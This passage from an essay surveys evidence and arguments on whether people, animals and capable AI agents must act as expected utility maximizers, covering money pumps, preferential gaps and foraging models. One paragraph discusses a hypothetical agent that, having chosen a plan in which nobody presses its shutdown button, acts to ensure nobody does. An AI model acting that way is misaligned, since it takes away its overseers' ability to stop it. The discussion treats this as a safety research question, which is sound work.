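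We can estimate how much this matters for the supermarket result. The correlation we observe between two noisy measures is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Within the supermarket, Chen and colleagues found correlations of 0.11 to 0.19 between one two-year period and another, so take 0.15 as the reliability there. In a second experiment with 302 customers, scores for risky choices had a correlation of 0.41 with scores for choices about sharing money, so take 0.4 for the experiment. Then even a perfect relationship would show up as

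√(0.15 × 0.4) ≈ 0.24,

and a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as about 0.05, which is too small to detect with 1,055 people. So the result counts against a strong general ability to be consistent, but not against a weak one. It is somewhat stronger than this calculation suggests, because some measures that assume more about people's tastes were more stable within the supermarket and still had no correlation with the experiment.

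### Noise or circular preferences

Much of this inconsistency may be noise. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, each subject repeated one earlier choice between options they had found almost equally good. Subjects gave the same answer 70.8% of the time, and the changes showed no systematic direction. Reversal rates of up to a third are common in such experiments.

Noise of this size can make orderly preferences look circular. Suppose someone ranks A above B and B above C, but in each choice picks the option they prefer only with probability q, independently of the other choices. If we ask about each of the three pairs once, the answers will form a circle with probability q(1 − q). If we ask about the same pair twice, the answers will differ with probability 2q(1 − q). Apparent circles are therefore half as common as changed answers. If 29% of answers change, about 15% of triples will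 look circular.

An obvious remedy, asking about each pair many times to see which option usually wins, can mislead if people's tastes vary. Someone might rank three options A > B > C a third of the time, B > C > A another third, and C > A > B the rest. They would then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. These majority choices form a cycle, although the person's preferences are transitive at every moment.

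There is a better test. Any single ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A". So for any mixture of rankings,

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

The changeable person is exactly at this limit. Someone who made each of these choices 90% of the time would have a total of 2.7, which no mixture of transitive rankings could explain.

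In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober used models of this kind to reconsider Amos Tversky's classic 1969 experiment on intransitive preferences, along with more than twenty other studies of people and animals. They concluded that the data from many of them are consistent with transitive preferences that vary. This supports transitivity more than it supports utility maximization, because a person whose ranking keeps changing does not have one utility function. Someone who offers that person the right trade at the right moment can still take their money.

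Chen and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that errors also contribute to the Allais pattern, which is some of the best-known evidence against expected utility. However, the pattern is too lopsided for random errors to explain all of it.

### Whether inconsistency is costly

Psychologists often assume that inconsistency costs people money. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), looked for evidence of this and found very little. Their search for studies of money pumps returned 107 articles, and none reported a real person being repeatedly exploited through circular preferences. They also asked the roughly 1,000 researchers on a professional mailing list for examples of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. They received ten suggestions, and of the studies that were new to them, they thought only one deserved a closer look.

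The most useful evidence they found concerns preference reversals, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated in 1971 with pairs of bets like these:

- *The safe bet*: a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1.
- *The long shot*: an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50.

Suppose a safe bet offers a good chance of a small prize, a long shot offers a small chance of a large one, and each is worth about $3.85 on average. Many people would rather play the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Suppose someone prices the safe bet at $3 and the long shot at $5. A trader can sell them the long shot for $5, swap it for the safe bet, which they prefer, and buy that back for $3. The person ends up with neither bet and $2 less than they started with.

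Of 1,036 articles on preference reversals and the rule they violate, only four tested whether people lost money this way. In three of them, people mostly stopped reversing once a trader began to exploit them. In an experiment by Todd Cherry and colleagues, the reversal rate fell from 33% to about half that after three rounds, and to less than 5% after nine. In another, by Chu and Chu, one group's reversals fell from 55 to one after three transactions. The fourth study found no drop in the number of reversals, which was already low, but the average loss per reversal fell by 39%.

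When no trader penalized their reversals, people learned less reliably to avoid them. In one experiment, reversals became much rarer over five rounds of an auction, but in another they did not decline over six rounds with real money. In a third, market experience removed the usual reversal and made the opposite one more common.

In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003), John List studied the endowment effect outside the laboratory, among traders of sports memorabilia and collectable pins. The effect is people's tendency to value something more once they own it, which conflicts with a utility function that depends only on what a person ends up with. Traders with more market experience behaved more as standard economic theory predicts. List found that this was at least partly because experience changed them, not just because people without the bias were more likely to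 become traders.

Arkes and colleagues go further and argue that coherence may have little to do with success. They cite a study of 125 academics, almost all economists, who estimated how common prostate cancer is and how accurate a screening test for it is. The study found zero correlation between how well each person's estimates fitted together under Bayes' rule and how close they were to the scientific evidence, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. In another study, with more than 800 participants, people who violated expected utility theory and were inconsistent over time earned more on average than people who did neither, even after the researchers controlled for attitudes to risk.

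The best reply comes from the arbitrage experiments, in which people did lose money through their inconsistency and most of them then changed their choices. If people generally respond like this, long-running money pumps should be rare even if inconsistency is costly, because the victims stop. Arkes and colleagues partly anticipate this by claiming that violations are not costly or that people learn to avoid them. But the second possibility is close to what defenders of the money-pump argument believe. Arkes and colleagues also acknowledge that a lack of evidence for costs is different from evidence that there are none, and most of the studies they found did not measure costs.

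Inconsistent choices can also waste money when nobody exploits them. Nobody cheated the shopper who paid 20 for groceries that could have cost 16. Such a loss is hard to notice, so it may continue much longer than one that a trader inflicts three times in ten minutes. The Dutch results on wealth fit this explanation but don't establish it.

The findings about accuracy and earnings undermine the use of coherence as a stand-in for good judgement. They damage expected utility theory less than they seem to, because the theory does not imply that coherent beliefs are true or that coherent people earn the most. Someone can be coherent and wrong about everything, and a coherent person may consistently prefer something else to money.

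### What the evidence supports, and for whom

Utility maximization is a good rough description of how people divide money between two simple options. Most people are far more consistent than random choosers. However, GARP tests whether a person's choices fit some utility function, not whether they maximize expected utility. Someone who put every point in the first account, whatever the prices, would score a perfect 1 in the Dutch experiment, although this often means buying the more expensive of two equally likely payoffs. To catch such mistakes, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each choice, with the accounts swapped, and the average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

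Many participants also seemed to favor the point where both accounts paid the same amount. Choi and colleagues suggest that this could reflect disappointment aversion, a dislike of doing worse than a safe option would have done. People with this aversion can satisfy GARP perfectly while violating expected utility theory.

Even people with high scores may not be calculating anything. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people whose choices were consistent with utility maximization often used simple rules that happened to produce the same choices. This as-if maximization may not continue when the choices change. We would expect the gap between the experiment and the supermarket if people have different habits for different settings.

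These findings don't establish what an agent with a different design would do. Choi and colleagues list several possible causes of GARP violations, including mistakes in carrying out a choice, the effort of working out the best option, framing, and reference points that change over time. A machine might never misclick but still be sensitive to how a question is worded. Chen and colleagues found that consistency varied with the season, the time of day and discounts in the supermarket, and with practice and cognitive ability in the experiment. Some of these causes have no obvious counterpart in a machine, so people's inconsistency is weak evidence that a machine would be inconsistent too.

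The limits of computation are a better candidate for transfer. Arkes and colleagues imagine someone with 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances. Checking every pair of these 3,000 beliefs for contradictions means making

3,000 × 2,999 ÷ 2 = 4,498,500

comparisons. They calculate that this would take over six years of working days at one second per pair, but it is really about 156 eight-hour days, and a computer could do it almost instantly. Checking pairs is not enough, though. "It is raining", "if it is raining, the match is off" and "the match is on" contain no contradictory pair, but they can't all be true. The number of possible combinations doubles with every added belief, and no known method can check large sets of beliefs quickly in every case. Faster agents would face this problem too, especially if they also had more beliefs.

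The findings of the arbitrage experiments may also apply to machines, but only conditionally. Most people soon dropped an inconsistency when it caused them repeated, obvious losses and they could do something about it. A machine that learns from its losses might do the same, perhaps faster. That would remove the inconsistencies that someone exploits, but leave those that nobody has found or that cause losses too small to notice.

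## Whether capable agents must avoid exploitation

In the arbitrage experiments, most people who kept losing money through inconsistent choices changed those choices. The coherence argument extends this to AI: capable systems will get rid of their inconsistencies, because inconsistencies cost them things they want. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro put the argument forward in 2007, and the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it. In outline:

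1. If an agent's preferences violate the axioms of expected utility theory, a trader can exploit it with a money pump.
2. No trader will be able to exploit a sufficiently capable agent.
3. So sufficiently capable agents will act as if they maximize expected utility.

The conclusion follows from the two premises and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, so critics have attacked the premises.

### Exploiting an agent that plans ahead

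In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson imagines an academic in 1955 choosing between three jobs: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each step up in prestige is worth $500 to them. But they prefer assistant to full, because the extra $1,000 matters more to them than the difference in prestige. They start with an offer of the full professorship, and the dean lets them swap it for the assistant post for $20. They then pay $20 to swap that for the associate post and another $20 to return to the full professorship, which leaves them with their original offer and $60 less.

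An academic who knew the dean's plan would avoid exploitation by stopping after the first trade, having paid $20 for a job they prefer to the original one. They would foresee that if they made the second trade and took the associate post, they would then pay to return to the full professorship, ending up where they began but poorer.

Gustafsson shows that the dean can still win by changing the order of the offers:

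1. Pay $20 now and keep the full professorship, with no further offers.
2. If not, take the associate post.
3. If not, take the assistant post.
4. If not, keep the full professorship for free.

The academic reasons backwards from the third offer. If they reached it, they would take the assistant post, since they prefer it to the full professorship. So the second offer is a choice between associate and assistant, and they would take associate. The first offer is then a choice between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate post, so they pay the $20. They could have kept the same job for free by refusing every offer, but they know they wouldn't refuse them all. If small changes in wealth don't alter their preferences, a longer version of the scheme can cost them over $1,000,000.

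A similar scheme works on people who make Allais's choices, which Yudkowsky simplifies in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* (2015). Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. Suppose such a person has a ticket with a 10% chance of reaching a second round, where it has a 90% chance of paying $5 million. Overall, the ticket gives them the 9% chance of $5 million that they prefer. But anyone who reaches the second round may swap the ticket for a sure $1 million, and this person knows they would. In effect, they have a 10% chance of $1 million, so they will pay a penny now for a ticket that doesn't allow the swap, although they could get the same result for free by not swapping.

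These schemes don't depend on the trader knowing more than the victim, so they are better evidence about capable agents than the original pump is. They show that an agent with circular preferences, or with this reversal between gambles, can lose money even if it plans perfectly.

### Agents with no preference either way

An agent can avoid both kinds of inconsistency and still not be an expected utility maximizer. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, argues that none of the theorems alignment researchers cite shows that every agent who isn't an expected utility maximizer is open to sure losses. The von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage theorems are not about exploitation. Dutch book arguments concern only the sure losses that come from having or updating degrees of belief in the wrong way.

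The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that agents must maximize expected utility to avoid exploitation. One policy dominates another if it does better in some circumstances and worse in none. Under the theorem, an agent's policy is undominated if and only if the agent maximizes expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the circumstances. However, the theorem applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

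Several commenters on Thornley's post considered this a quibble. They replied that the theorems exist and bear on coherence, and that few people believe a powerful AI must satisfy every axiom exactly. A system that was inconsistent only in one trivial matter would violate the axioms but behave no differently in practice. This is a fair reply to the post's title, but it doesn't address completeness, which an agent could violate in many important choices.

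Thornley argues that an agent can violate completeness even if it always chooses something when it has to, because there are two ways to lack a preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot if it gains a dollar. Someone with what Thornley calls a preferential gap, say between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, may still have no preference if the egg comes with a dollar. In both cases the person may pick arbitrarily, so a single choice does not reveal whether they are indifferent or have a gap. The way to tell is to improve one option slightly and see whether they now prefer it.

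Call the egg A, the album B, and the egg minus a dollar A−. The agent prefers A to A− but has a gap between B and each of them. It starts with A and knows that it will face up to two choices:

- *First choice*: keep A, or give it up for B and go on to the second choice.
- *Second choice*: keep B, or swap it for A−.

Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences, so it might make both and lose a dollar. But it can also keep the album without acting against any preference, whereas the academic can escape the dean's revised scheme only by acting against one.

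Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. This always avoids the loss, because an agent that has given up A won't take A−. He also argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent knows which trades are coming, can reason backwards, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent passes up A to reach a choice between B and C. It would do this only if at least one of them is not worse than A. If B is worse than A, the policy requires C. That would go against the agent's preferences only if it preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, it would also prefer A to C. Both options would be worse than A, so the agent would not have passed up A.

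Gustafsson has a money pump for preferential gaps too. It relies on the principle that only the options an agent can still reach should affect whether a choice is rational. Once the agent has swapped the egg for the album, keeping the egg is no longer an option, so it isn't irrational to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. Yet making both swaps is irrational, since the agent pays a dollar to end up with the egg it started with. Gustafsson concludes that the first swap must be the mistake. A rational agent should therefore refuse to give up an option if it might later end up with a worse version of that option and can't end up with anything it prefers.

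A trader can turn this caution against the agent. The agent again starts with the egg, and the trader makes four offers, stopping when the agent accepts one:

1. The egg minus $1.
2. The egg minus $2.
3. The album.
4. The album minus $1.

An agent that refuses all four offers keeps the egg for nothing. But at the fourth offer, it might choose either the egg or the album minus $1, so at the third it takes the album to avoid ending up with the album minus $1. At the second, it might choose either the egg minus $2 or the album. So at the first, it pays $1 to keep the egg, because refusing could leave it with the egg minus $2.

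An agent that follows Thornley's policy doesn't need this caution. If it refuses the egg minus $1, it won't accept the egg minus $2, and if it refuses the album, it won't accept the album minus $1. It ends up with the egg or the album and has lost nothing. Gustafsson would object that a rational agent has no reason to care about options that are no longer available. That may be right about rationality, but it is much weaker as a prediction about AI, because an agent can follow the policy whether or not philosophers consider it rational, and it does better if it does. The agent does have to remember what it has turned down, and if it forgets, it could lose the dollar.

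Completeness also matters for the other axioms. Gustafsson assumes it in his arguments for transitivity and for the stronger version of independence that the theorem needs, but not in his arguments against circular preferences and Allais-type reversals.

Gustafsson finds only what he calls almost a money-pump argument for continuity. Someone violates continuity if they prefer two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death for the second bar. This person will pay a cent to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death, or even a one-in-a-trillion risk. The second payment buys a tiny amount of safety, so it isn't a sure loss, though it may seem foolish. The philosopher Adam Bales points out that an AI that considered some outcome infinitely bad might act like this and still not be easy to exploit. If a stranger offered to prevent the outcome for £100, the AI would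 have to consider whether the stranger was lying and whether the money could do more good elsewhere.

### Whether agents gain by filling the gaps

Avoiding sure losses may not be enough to make incomplete preferences stable. John Wentworth used to think that they were harmless, but in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) he and David Lorell argue that agents with such preferences have a reason to complete them. In their example, John and David share a pizza and will swap it for another only if both of them prefer the new one. Three of the toppings have these utilities:

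| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

As a pair, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. John vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni.

Suppose John and David would get 30 mushroom, 30 anchovy and 40 pepperoni pizzas over 100 evenings. Before the first evening, they sign a contract under which John lets 10 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and David lets 10 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. They then get 20 mushroom, 30 anchovy and 50 pepperoni, and each gains 10 units of utility because each values pepperoni one unit more than mushroom. In Wentworth and Lorell's version, each person gives up his veto at random, with probabilities that keep the expected amount of anchovy constant.

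They generalize this to any agent that prefers one option to another and has no preference between a third option and either of them. Such an agent can gain by committing in advance to more complete preferences, and the gains run out only when a utility function fits its preferences. (This function only ranks a finite set of options. It does not establish that the agent would maximize expected utility when choosing between lotteries.)

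John and David miss out on pepperoni partly because they don't look ahead. Thornley notes that an agent can forgo a sure gain if it trades only when it strictly prefers the new option. If the pair knew that a swap to anchovy would lead to an offer of pepperoni, they could accept both trades. An agent that can't look ahead won't notice what it is missing, so it has no reason of its own to change. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their agents are oddly far-sighted when signing contracts and short-sighted when trading. They suggest that this makes sense if something else, such as a designer or a training process, sets the agent's preferences beforehand. That is roughly how developers produce AI systems, so the argument is more relevant to training than to an agent's own reflection.

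Even a designer doesn't always gain. In another example of Thornley's, a short-sighted agent picks A with probability p and B otherwise. Half the time, picking B would have led to an offer of something better than A, and half the time, picking A would have led to an offer of something better than B. The probability that the agent misses a sure improvement on what it picked is

0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.5,

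whatever the value of p. Committing the agent to A or to B makes no difference. If the first situation comes up 60% of the time, always picking B lowers the probability to 0.4. So the designer needs to know something about which offers the agent will get. Wentworth and Lorell also recognize that two parties with different beliefs about future offers may not find a contract that both want to sign.

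A separate question is whether an agent that avoids all sure losses will end up acting as if its preferences were complete. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid both accepting sure losses and forgoing sure gains, even under uncertainty. They do this by comparing whole plans and picking any that no other available plan beats. Wentworth replied that once such an agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if it had complete preferences favoring that plan. This matters because Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to build agents that let people shut them down. If the agent starts by picking a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, it may then make sure that nobody does.

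Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but its original choice was arbitrary. He also proves limits on how far the gaps in the agent's preferences can close when it comes across options it had never considered. These results support the claim that the agent's preferences are incomplete, but Wentworth is right that safety depends on what the agent does after it has picked a plan.

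One of Thornley's critics challenged him to describe a highly intelligent and useful system that has incomplete preferences but isn't obviously foolish. Another commenter offered three examples: a system that would need too many resources to compare everything, one that copies the incomplete preferences of humans, and one that does nothing when it detects that a situation is unlike its training. None of these seems obviously foolish, and the third might be a sensible safety measure.

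### Whether immunity is worth its cost

The premise that nobody will be able to exploit capable agents is based on the effort that goes into making them capable. Developers work to improve their systems, customers abandon the worse ones, and AI increasingly helps to improve AI. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, all of this should make systems less exploitable. Bales accepts that it probably will to some extent, but argues that complete immunity is unlikely to be worth what it would take to achieve.

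One reason is that a money pump does no harm until somebody operates it. To exploit an AI's circular preferences about a rare mineral, a trader would have to know about them, want to take advantage of them, and have some of the mineral. Immunity to money pumps also doesn't protect an agent from most of what we ordinarily call exploitation. Fraudsters lie, employers use their economic power, and investors profit from knowing more than the people they trade with. All of these can work on a perfectly coherent agent, so a rival who can't use a money pump may just use something else. (Circumstances can also lead an inconsistent agent into a loss without any trader, but that is a reason to fix the inconsistencies that come up often, not all of them.)

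Becoming more coherent takes effort that could go into something more useful. An AI that trades shares might gain far more from better financial reasoning than from removing a circular preference that no one has noticed.

Maximizing expected utility also takes a great deal of computation. Suppose an agent describes the world with 100 yes-or-no facts, which have 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Calculating an expected utility by going through them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Acting as if it had done the calculation doesn't avoid the difficulty, because an agent that always made the same choices would have to solve the same problem in some other way. Bales doesn't consider this decisive. The calculation is easy with a coarser description of the world, and an agent can use approximations, or maximize expected utility only in the situations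 it is likely to face. But a coarse description misses details, and closer approximations generally take more computation.

An AI might also not want its successors to be coherent. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To make a successor with coherent preferences, it has to drop one of these. If the successor prefers A to C instead, it may pay to trade C for A, which the original AI would consider a change for the worse.

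Bales adds that company boards survive fierce competition even though majority voting can give them circular preferences. He concludes that the downsides of full immunity plausibly outweigh the benefits. Nobody has measured either, and the balance could change as computation gets cheaper or as AI systems get better at finding one another's weaknesses. But his argument doesn't depend on precise figures, because many inconsistencies have an expected loss close to zero, and removing one is worthwhile only if that loss is greater than the resources needed to find and fix it.

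### Pressure towards coherence

The pressure towards coherence that Katja Grace describes for AI Impacts will change an agent without outside help only if something like four conditions hold:

- The agent can detect the inconsistency.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough for the agent to make it a priority.
- The prospect of loss motivates the agent to become coherent.
- The agent is able to change its own preferences.

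The people in the arbitrage experiments mostly met these conditions, while the shopper who overpaid for rice and beans failed the first.

Someone with power over the agent, such as its developer, could also make the change. But developers mainly want a system to act on their preferences, and they may not care whether it is otherwise coherent. Training might remove a system's wasteful trades while leaving inconsistencies that don't affect its score.

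When the pressure does make an agent more coherent, Grace expects its aims to stay mostly intact. Suppose an agent will buy or sell a red ball for anything between 10 and 15 blue ones. A trader can sell it a red ball for 15 blue ones and buy the ball back for 10, gaining 5 each time. The agent is more likely to settle on a fixed price of 12 than to develop an unrelated desire. It would then waste less and so pursue balls more effectively. This is a plausible reason to expect more coherent agents to be more goal-directed, though under Thornley's policy, agents may also be able to stop the waste by remembering which offers they have refused.

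### Looking coherent to people

On Arbital, Yudkowsky argues that advanced agents will look coherent to us, though he agrees that perfect coherence would take too much computation. If an inconsistency is simple enough for people to predict, a more capable agent can also find it with little computation. If it also causes large enough losses to be worth our attention, the agent, or whatever process shaped it, will probably have removed it. So we shouldn't expect to name a large mistake that such an agent will make.

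He gives an example of an inconsistency that could remain. Someone asks an agent how likely a mathematical statement is to be true, and then how likely it is that the statement and a certain lemma are both true. If the lemma suggests a proof, the agent may give the pair a higher probability than it gave the statement alone, which is inconsistent because the pair can be true only if the statement is. An observer could notice this afterwards but would have trouble predicting it.

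Yudkowsky also lists ways the argument could fail. Some inconsistencies might be predictable but harmless, so agents would have no reason to remove them. Developers might get a powerful system by running fixed algorithms with enormous computing power, while preventing it from modifying itself. There may even be something better than expected utility theory that nobody has discovered. He therefore advises against making a system's safety depend on the assumption that it is coherent.

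This version avoids most of Bales's objections because it concerns only mistakes that are harmful to the agent and easy to find. But it supports a weaker conclusion than the original. An agent that follows Thornley's policy makes no such mistakes, yet it isn't an expected utility maximizer. We also can't infer what an agent wants from the absence of visible mistakes, since any behaviour fits some utility function.

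### What could count against the argument

These arguments best support the claim that capable agents will tend to stop being inconsistent in ways that repeatedly leave them worse off, if they or their trainers can detect the loss and change the behaviour. That claim doesn't imply that they will have complete preferences, satisfy continuity, or be consistent in situations that rarely arise.

Researchers could test this by giving AI systems of increasing capability a budget and a goal that depends on it, then repeatedly offering them trades like the dean's. The systems would need to remember their losses or be trained on the results. If the more capable systems still lost as much in the twentieth round as in the first, that would be evidence against even this modest version. Inconsistent answers to a questionnaire would be much weaker evidence, because the system loses nothing by giving them.

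A different experiment could challenge the stronger claim that capable agents will be expected utility maximizers. Researchers could offer a system the same two options many times, then slightly improve one and repeat the test. An indifferent system would switch to the improved option, but a system with a preferential gap could keep choosing each option about as often as before. A highly capable system that did this across many important choices, and still never ended up with something worse than it had turned down, would be a counterexample.

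## Animals whose inconsistent choices may be optimal

Biologists have reported circular preferences in birds, bees and worms. If losses push agents towards consistency, we might expect animals to be more consistent than this. Natural selection has penalized wasteful foraging for hundreds of millions of years, and a missed meal harms a bird more than a lost dollar harms a student. Some biologists see these circular preferences as mistakes, but others have shown that the best possible forager would sometimes choose in the same way.

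### Three meanings of rationality

In 2006 the biologist Alex Kacelnik argued that people who disagree about whether animals are rational often mean different things by "rational". Philosophers and psychologists usually mean that a belief or action results from sound reasoning. Economists mean that choices are consistent, so that some utility function fits them. Biologists mean that behaviour maximizes fitness (roughly, an animal's success in passing on its genes) in the conditions in which its species evolved. Melissa Bateson (2010) notes in an encyclopedia article on animal rationality that the term can describe either how an animal chooses or what results from its choices.

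An agent can satisfy one of these standards and fail another. A bird that always took the smaller of two meals would be consistent but would probably starve. A person who decides after careful thought not to have children may be reasoning well, but isn't maximizing fitness. A worm with 302 neurons presumably doesn't reason, but it may forage about as well as its body allows. *Peacemaking among Inconsistent Rationalities?* (Berg and Gigerenzer, 2006) discusses animals that occasionally try a food source that yields less energy. This is sensible if the poorer source might have improved since the last visit, even though it can look inconsistent.

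### Inconsistent choices in experiments

Gray jays live in the northern forests of North America and store hundreds of food items a day. In 1997, twelve semi-tame wild jays in an Ontario park took part in an experiment with two wire-mesh tubes containing raisins. The larger rewards were further into the tubes, where the jays presumably felt less safe.

| Option | Raisins | Distance into the tube |
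|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 28 cm |
| b | 2 | 42 cm |
| c | 3 | 56 cm |

Each bird chose 50 times between each pair. On average, the jays chose a over b 71% of the time and b over c 82% of the time. If each option had a fixed value, they should have chosen a over c at least 82% of the time, but they did so only 48% of the time.

This is strong evidence against fixed values, but weaker evidence of circular preferences. Any mixture of transitive rankings has to satisfy the inequality used earlier for people whose tastes vary. For the jays, the average total is

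P(a over b) + P(b over c) + P(c over a) ≈ 0.71 + 0.82 + 0.52 = 2.05,

which is just above the limit of 2. Eight of the twelve birds exceeded the limit, but the average excess is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 0.04, so chance could explain it. This fits what Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober concluded about many similar studies.

In 1994, Sharoni Shafir reported a similar pattern in honeybees. Some had intransitive preferences among artificial flowers that differed in depth and in how much nectar they held.

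*Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects within single sensory neurons* (2019) reports a clearer cycle in the nematode worm *C. elegans*. Worms preferred the odour of trimethylthiazole to that of isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The cycle did not arise from pooling the choices of worms with different rankings. The researchers searched for three odours that would produce a cycle and then adjusted the doses, so the experiment shows that such cycles can occur but not that they are common.

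Animals' preferences can also depend on which other options are present. Bateson and colleagues (2002) gave sixteen wild hummingbirds a choice between a flower with a small amount of sweet nectar and one with more nectar that was less sweet. They added a decoy that had less nectar than either flower and a sugar concentration between the two. The decoy made seven of the birds choose one of the original flowers more often, which an extra option should never do. In another paper, Bateson (2002) argued that we can explain such results only by assuming that animals value each option relative to the others on offer.

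An organism doesn't need a brain to make inconsistent choices. Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman (2011) tested a slime mould, a single-celled organism that avoids light, with foods that differed in quality and in how brightly lit they were. Its choices between two foods were transitive, but it violated another condition of consistency by choosing one food more often after they added a worse alternative.

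Results for capuchin monkeys are also mixed. Keith Chen, Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos (2006) taught capuchins to trade tokens for food. When one food became cheaper and the researchers adjusted the monkeys' budgets, the monkeys bought more of it, as utility maximizers would. The monkeys then chose between two traders who gave the same amount of apple on average. One trader showed one piece and sometimes added another, while the other showed two and sometimes took one away. The monkeys preferred the trader who sometimes added a piece, which looks like loss aversion, the human tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. However, Alan Silberberg and colleagues (2008) argued that the monkeys may have simply disliked waiting longer for their food.

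### Circular choices that maximize survival

Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer showed in 2007 that an animal can choose intransitively because it is maximizing its fitness. In their model, the best choice depends on the animal's energy reserves and on the options it will have in the future. An animal that can get a large meal whenever it needs one can choose the safe option most of the time, but it has to take risks more often if its only alternative to the safe option is a poor one.

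A simplified case with invented numbers shows how this can produce a cycle. An animal makes ten foraging trips in a day and needs 18 units of energy to survive the night. Any more than that is useless. On every trip, it has a choice between the same two of these three sites:

| Site | Energy per trip | Chance per trip that a predator kills the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Thicket | 1 | 0 |
| Orchard | 5 | 1% |
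| Roadside | 2 | 2% |

*Thicket or orchard.* Ten trips to the thicket would yield 10 units, 8 fewer than the animal needs. Replacing a thicket trip with an orchard trip adds 4 units, so the animal goes to the orchard twice and to the thicket eight times. Its chance of survival is 0.99² ≈ 0.98.

When the animal can choose between the orchard and the roadside, it always goes to the orchard, because the orchard has more food and less danger. Its chance of survival is 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90.

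When the options are the thicket and the roadside, the animal needs eight trips to the roadside, because each adds only 1 unit, and can make only two to the thicket. Its chance of survival is 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85.

Judged by its trips, the animal would seem to prefer the thicket to the orchard 80% of the time, the orchard to the roadside every time, and the roadside to the thicket 80% of the time. These proportions add up to 2.6, and no mixture of transitive rankings could produce a total above 2. But the animal has made no mistakes, because when the alternative is the thicket, it visits the roadside more often than it would visit the orchard *because* the roadside is worse.

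The effect of reserves is easiest to see late in the day. With four trips left and 14 units in reserve, the animal can stay in the thicket. With only 10 units, it needs 8 more. If the orchard is available, one trip there and three to the thicket are enough, but if the only alternative is the roadside, it has to spend all four trips there.

A trader who noticed the cycle could not use it to drain the animal's food. The animal would give up food for a swap only if the swap raised its chance of surviving, and a series of such swaps could not return it to the same position with less food.

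Time can have a similar effect. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* describes a later model by McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Houston (2014), and compares the animal to a developer who has six months to renovate and sell houses, one at a time. House A would take two months and make £20,000, while house B would take all six and make £50,000, so B is the better of the two. But if house C is also available, and would take four months and make £40,000, the developer should buy A and C and make £60,000. For an animal, the equivalent of renovation time is the time it spends eating or storing each item.

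A model of this kind may explain the jays, which were storing the raisins and not eating them. The value of an option is

e − d − γh,

where e is the energy in the food, d is the cost of the distance, h is the time the bird needs to collect and store it, and γ is the rate at which the bird expects to gain energy afterwards. That rate depends on which pair is on offer and on how often the bird will choose the worse option by mistake. With suitable numbers, the model produces intransitive choices if mistakes are frequent, but not if they are rare. This means that the jays' behaviour could have been adaptive. A much simpler rule would also fit, though. The birds may have preferred the safer option unless the other had at least two more raisins.

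### Telling good foraging from bad

Circular choices alone therefore don't show that an animal is failing to optimize. For the same reason, we can't infer that an animal's immediate choices will be consistent just because it maximizes its long-run survival. To predict those choices, we also need to know its reserves, how much time it has, and what it expects to find later.

The inconsistency disappears if we describe the options more fully. *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives*, a forum post about the 2014 model, points out that preferring A to B when more B is likely to be available later doesn't imply preferring A to B in all circumstances. The foraging animal's preferences between plans for the whole day satisfy the axioms, since it always prefers the plan with the better chance of survival. The original description of its options left out the rest of the day,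 just as the description of the dinner guest who leaves the last apple left out manners.

This defense could excuse almost any behaviour, so we need evidence for the missing detail beyond the choices it is meant to explain. Cynthia Schuck-Paim, Lorena Pompilio and Kacelnik provided some in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (2004). As a journal summary of the study, *Are Animals As Irrational As Humans?* (2004), explains, experimenters can describe the options to people, but animals have to learn about them by trying them. An animal that has been learning about a poor option may therefore be hungrier when the test begins. In experiments with starlings, adding a decoy changed the birds' choices when it also led to differences in their energy state, but not when the researchers removed those differences. If the decoy had simply confused the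 birds, controlling their energy state should not have mattered.

Some inconsistencies have no such explanation. The worms' cycle came from odours altering one another's effects within single neurons, which looks more like a side effect of the worm's wiring than an adaptation for survival. The wiring could still be worth having if it helps the worm in more common situations.

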